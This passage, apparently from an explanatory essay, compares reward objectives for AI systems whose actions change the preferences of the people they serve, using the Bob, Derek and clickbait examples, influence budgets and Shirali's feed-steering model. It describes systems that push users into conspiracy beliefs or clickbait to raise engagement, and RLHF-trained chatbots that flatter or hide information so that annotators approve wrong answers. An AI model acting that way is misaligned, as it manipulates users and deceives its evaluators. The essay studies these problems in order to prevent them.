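If no horizon is safe, designers could instead change whose scores the system maximises. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight objectives using Bob, the clickbait example and an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. In the last example, a man called Derek has the ambition, above all others, to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. He is not pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would score each step of that life at −10.

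The table shows what a system would do under each objective if Bob starts in his natural state, Derek starts out ambitious and the reader of the news starts out trusting.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Bob | Derek | News reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at each step | Conspiracy content | Leave alone | News, then clickbait at the last step |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | Leave alone | Make a poet | Clickbait |
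| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | Conspiracy content | Make a poet until the last step | News |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have been at each step without the system | Leave alone | Make a poet | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person as they are at each step, but the system must not alter how they change | Leave alone | Leave alone | News |
| Myopic reward | The person as they are now, for the next step only | Leave alone | Make a poet | Clickbait while trust lasts |
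| Privileged reward | One version that the designers consider right | Depends on the version | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version, each of which can veto the policy | Leave alone | Leave alone | News |

Diana's column would match Bob's, with nudges in place of conspiracy content. Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD are sure to leave both Bob and Derek alone, but they also leave Diana sedentary.

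### Real-time reward

Real-time reward adds up the scores people give at each step. It is appealing because the person living through a moment seems the best judge of it. Feeds trained by reinforcement learning use something close to this objective, because each click is the user's response at that moment.

Besides failing Bob, this objective can override a preference that every version of a person shares. Suppose a person originally scores a step 5 if the system does nothing and 0 if it influences them. Once influenced, they score a step 25 if it does nothing and 20 if it influences them again. Both versions prefer the system to do nothing. But over ten steps, doing nothing totals 50, while influencing the person for nine steps and then doing nothing totals 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185, because the influenced person scores both actions higher.

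A defender of real-time reward could reply that the influenced person is better off, so the system is right to influence them. This reply works only if a score of 20 from one version of the person means four times as much as a score of 5 from another. Carroll, Foote and colleagues point out that philosophers dispute such comparisons, and that methods which learn people's preferences from feedback don't guarantee that the scales match. Bob's two versions could also exaggerate. If natural Bob lowered his score for conspiracy content far enough to protect himself, influenced Bob could raise his in response, and so on indefinitely.

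Clicks on a feed are easy to compare because each counts as 1, whoever makes it. The company can therefore add up its reward, but clicks don't measure how well off people are, so the total doesn't help anyone decide which version of a user to serve.

### Initial reward

A system can judge every later step by the scores the person gave at the start. This resembles the remedy for reward tampering in which an agent judges its plans by its current reward function. The person's later scores don't count, so the system would seem to have no reason to change them.

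The objective has two main problems. One is lock-in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the best policy is to keep him one. If he returned to his natural state by chance, the system would influence him again and ignore his objections. Retraining the system on his current preferences may not help, because by then he may ask for more of the same. A therapy chatbot might likewise keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that its user endorsed at the start but would otherwise have come to question.

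Lock-in can also mean preventing people from trying things. Carroll, Foote and colleagues describe a cooking game in which players come to enjoy whatever task they do. One player at first likes only delivering finished soups. A robot that serves this player's initial preferences has a reason to stop them from carrying an onion to a pot, even when carrying it would improve the team's score, because they might come to like the task.

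The other problem is that serving someone's initial preferences can change the person. Derek wants to be a poet, so the system motivates him to become one, and this turns him into someone who hates being a poet. The system has no direct incentive to change what he wants, but the change is a side effect of giving him the life he initially wanted. It then keeps him a poet because his initial preferences still favor it. The system could make Derek arbitrarily unhappy this way without affecting its reward.

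A system that kept checking Derek's current preferences would do better. It would encourage him while he was ambitious and stop once he was unhappy. But it would still lead him into a life he disliked, because it would judge each plan only by what he wanted when it made the plan.

### Final reward

People often understand their choices better in hindsight, which is the argument for using their final scores to judge everything that came before. But using final scores gives a system even more freedom to influence people than real-time reward does, because the objections they had along the way don't count. With Bob, the system gets more reward by influencing him even at a horizon of one step, because showing him a conspiracy theory turns him into someone who scores that step at +100, while doing nothing would get 10.

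For Derek, the best policy keeps him working as a poet until the last step and then lets him stop. His ambition returns in time for him to approve of those years in retrospect, although he hated them as they happened.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback can resemble this objective. An annotator judges a chatbot's reply after reading it, so a reply can affect that judgement by flattering them or hiding information. Wen and colleagues' evaluators, who were in this position, approved more wrong answers after the model was trained this way. The comparison is loose because it treats a change in someone's opinion of a single reply as a change in their preferences.

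### Natural shifts

The natural-shifts objective scores each step by the preferences the person would have had at that point if the system had done nothing. Carroll and colleagues used a similar idea in their earlier penalty on preference shifts, with random recommendations as the baseline. The natural-shifts objective avoids one form of lock-in because it accounts for changes in preferences that would have happened anyway.

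Scoring every step by the preferences a person would have had without the system doesn't help Derek. He would have stayed ambitious, so the system uses his ambitious preferences and makes him a poet. The method also does badly with clickbait. A reader who had seen only news would still trust the service and would rate clickbait highly, so the system keeps showing clickbait to a real reader who has stopped trusting the service.

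The objective also doesn't reward the system for helping someone improve on their natural course. If a person would have remained addicted without the system, the objective scores the system's attempts to help by the preferences that person would have had while addicted.

### Constraints, myopia and privileged versions

Constrained real-time reward goes further and forbids the system to change how the person's cognitive state develops. Within that limit, the system maximises the scores the person gives at the time. This protects Bob and Derek, but often the only policy it permits is to do nothing. For example, a tutor could not teach a student anything that affected how the student evaluated later lessons.

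Myopic reward removes any benefit from later scores. This isn't enough in Derek's case, because encouraging him already appeals to his ambition at the next step. It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. Suppose a recommender predicts how long a user will keep watching in the session after each video, then picks the video with the highest prediction. It makes one choice at a time, but its predictions depend on what the system will show later. Each time engineers retrain it on data from the latest version, it improves on that version's choices. Carroll, Foote and colleagues argue that if the predictions are accurate and users' behaviour follows stable rules, repeated retraining leads to the same policy as reinforcement learning over the whole session. Real services meet these conditions only roughly.

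With privileged reward, the designers decide which version of the person is right. One well-known proposal, Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, would use what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, but the designers can't ask these hypothetical people what they want. The designers could also choose the wrong version. If they privilege the ambitious Derek, the system again makes him a poet.

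### A veto for every version of the person

The last objective, ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability"), allows a policy only if every version of the person considers it at least as good as having the system do nothing. Among the allowed policies, the system picks one that cannot be improved for any version without making it worse for another. Each version compares policies only on its own scale, so designers don't have to decide whether one version's score of 20 is worth more than another's score of 5.

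This can permit a system to influence someone. Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI system could persuade them to become either. The cook they might become would prefer cooking and the teacher would prefer teaching, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying undecided is worst. The system is therefore allowed to push Taylor towards either career.

Such agreement will often be missing. Natural Bob vetoes conspiracy content, which seems right, but tired Diana vetoes the nudge to exercise. Every version of a person that some policy could produce also gets a veto, however objectionable the means of producing it. A feed could therefore be unable to help a user because it could have turned that user into a fanatic who would dislike the help, even though it never will.

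Carroll, Foote and colleagues acknowledge that ParetoUD may often allow only inaction. They suggest that if a system has no action that every version of the person would accept, its designers should reconsider whether to build it. That is a reasonable warning about a feed like Bob's, but following it would also rule out many useful teachers and trainers.

### Which influence is legitimate?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues assumed that the system knows how every version of a person would score each action and how each action would change that person. Missing data about people's stated preferences therefore can't explain the difficulties with any of the eight objectives. Real developers would have to learn both the scores and the effects.

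Carroll, Foote and colleagues conclude that there may be no single best policy when preferences change. Parfit argued that people always evaluate their lives from some point in time, so nobody has a timeless view from which to settle disagreements between their past and future selves. Carroll, Foote and colleagues also doubt that each person has a true set of preferences underneath the changes, and argue that developers couldn't find it anyway. People's feedback mixes what they value with mistakes, moods and temptation, and separating these requires assumptions about how people err.

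Designers can either limit a system to help that nobody could object to, which may leave it doing very little, or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk being wrong. Carroll, Foote and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves. This is only partly reassuring, because a system could test thousands of approaches on millions of people to find the one that works best, and a friend helping someone off the couch has not done that.

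Their formalism lacks a direct way for people to say which changes in themselves they would welcome. Its reward functions score what happens, but not the change from one reward function to another. They suggest adding preferences about such changes to capture what makes influence legitimate.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that whether an AI system should follow a change in someone's moral preferences depends on how the change came about. The system should follow "legitimate" changes but might ignore "illegitimate" ones. If people's answers change because they have formed settled views, the later answers should count, but if they have stopped thinking about all the information in front of them, perhaps the earlier ones should. Developers therefore need to know why an answer changed, which they may not be able to tell from the answers alone.

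Keeping the system's target fixed doesn't solve the problem either. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that values also change between generations and when living conditions shift suddenly. A fixed target would stop matching society's values even if the system had influenced nobody.

### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD tends to make the system do nothing. They think AI systems inevitably shape what people want, so designers should limit the influence instead of trying to eliminate it. Their system would maximise an estimate of the person's well-being, subject to several constraints.

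One constraint is an influence budget. Designers choose a baseline policy, and at each step they measure the distance between the person's expected preferences under the system and under the baseline. The sum of these distances must not exceed a budget B, and no single distance may exceed a limit δ. The baseline could be minimal intervention. In education it could be a human tutor, so that a system could teach a student a great deal without using up its budget.

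Suppose a user's interest in celebrity feuds would stay at 20 on a 100-point scale under the baseline, but a feed raises it to 22 in the first week and keeps it there. Each week then adds a distance of 2, so a budget of 20 runs out after ten weeks even though the user changed only once. Any lasting change uses up the budget in this way, even a welcome one.

Kanwal and Tran intend the limit δ to control how fast people change, but their formula restricts how far someone can get from the baseline at any step. With a limit of 5, a feed could move a user 5 points in one week, but could not let them drift 6 points over a year. Limiting speed would require comparing each week with the one before.

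Using expected preferences can also hide large shifts that cancel out on average. Suppose a feed is equally likely to move a moderate 30 points to the left or 30 points to the right. If designers measure opinions as positions on a scale, the expected position doesn't change, so the feed uses none of its budget. This matters for Russell's argument, in which feeds push people towards whichever extreme is nearest.

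Two of the other constraints bear on Bob. One requires that the person, looking back with their final preferences, endorse what happened. Influenced Bob would, so this constraint has the same weakness as final reward. The other forbids the system from increasing factual errors in beliefs that shape people's preferences. This would stop it from showing Bob false conspiracy theories, even if he later approved, but still let it nudge Diana to exercise. The constraint can separate the two cases because it uses information missing from their scores. It would not help with tastes that involve no factual error, such as a growing interest in celebrity feuds.

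Kanwal and Tran leave others to choose the size of the budget, the measure of distance and the baseline. They acknowledge that no intervention is an inadequate baseline when a person's existing preferences involve harm, as in addiction or discrimination. The system may then need to influence the person more than the budget allows.

### What users must do to steer a feed

Users can also try to correct a feed themselves. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) calculates how far ahead they would have to think. In this model, a deliberate part of the mind decides whether to engage with an item, and an impulsive part determines for how long. The feed responds to users' choices in whatever way maximises engagement.

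One of Shirali's examples is a person who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. The singer's songs keep them listening longer, so the feed is more likely to play them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a calm song is worth 10 to this listener and one of the singer's songs is worth 8, and that many other listeners want the singer, so the feed plays the singer by default.

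If the listener accepts every song, each is worth 8. If they refuse the first, they get nothing from it, but the feed learns which kind of listener they are and plays calm songs worth 10 from then on. With a discount factor of γ, refusing pays if

10γ > 8

so γ must exceed 0.8. Shirali expresses this as an effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which here must be longer than five songs. In general it must exceed

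value of the better item ÷ (value of the better item − value of the tempting item)

If the singer's songs were worth 9, the listener would have to look more than ten songs ahead. The closer the two values are, the more patience it takes to steer the feed. Listeners without that patience accept whatever the feed plays, which serves the algorithm's objective instead of their own.

A small button that signals disinterest can make this easier, even if using it takes some effort, because the listener no longer has to refuse the singer's songs every time. Suppose clicking it lowers the listener's payoff by 1, and the singer's songs hold their attention for twice as long as calm ones. The horizon they need then falls from 5 songs to 3.5. The controls that Meta has added to Facebook and Instagram could help in a similar way if its feeds give them enough weight.

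Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them, that the algorithm has access to their strategies, and that their interests stay fixed during a session. The model also treats the deliberate part's judgement as the user's true interest, which makes it a form of privileged reward. But a feed may change that judgement over many sessions. If the listener came to value hearing the singer's songs while working at 11, they would have no reason to refuse the songs, and their interests would count as aligned with the feed's under the model.
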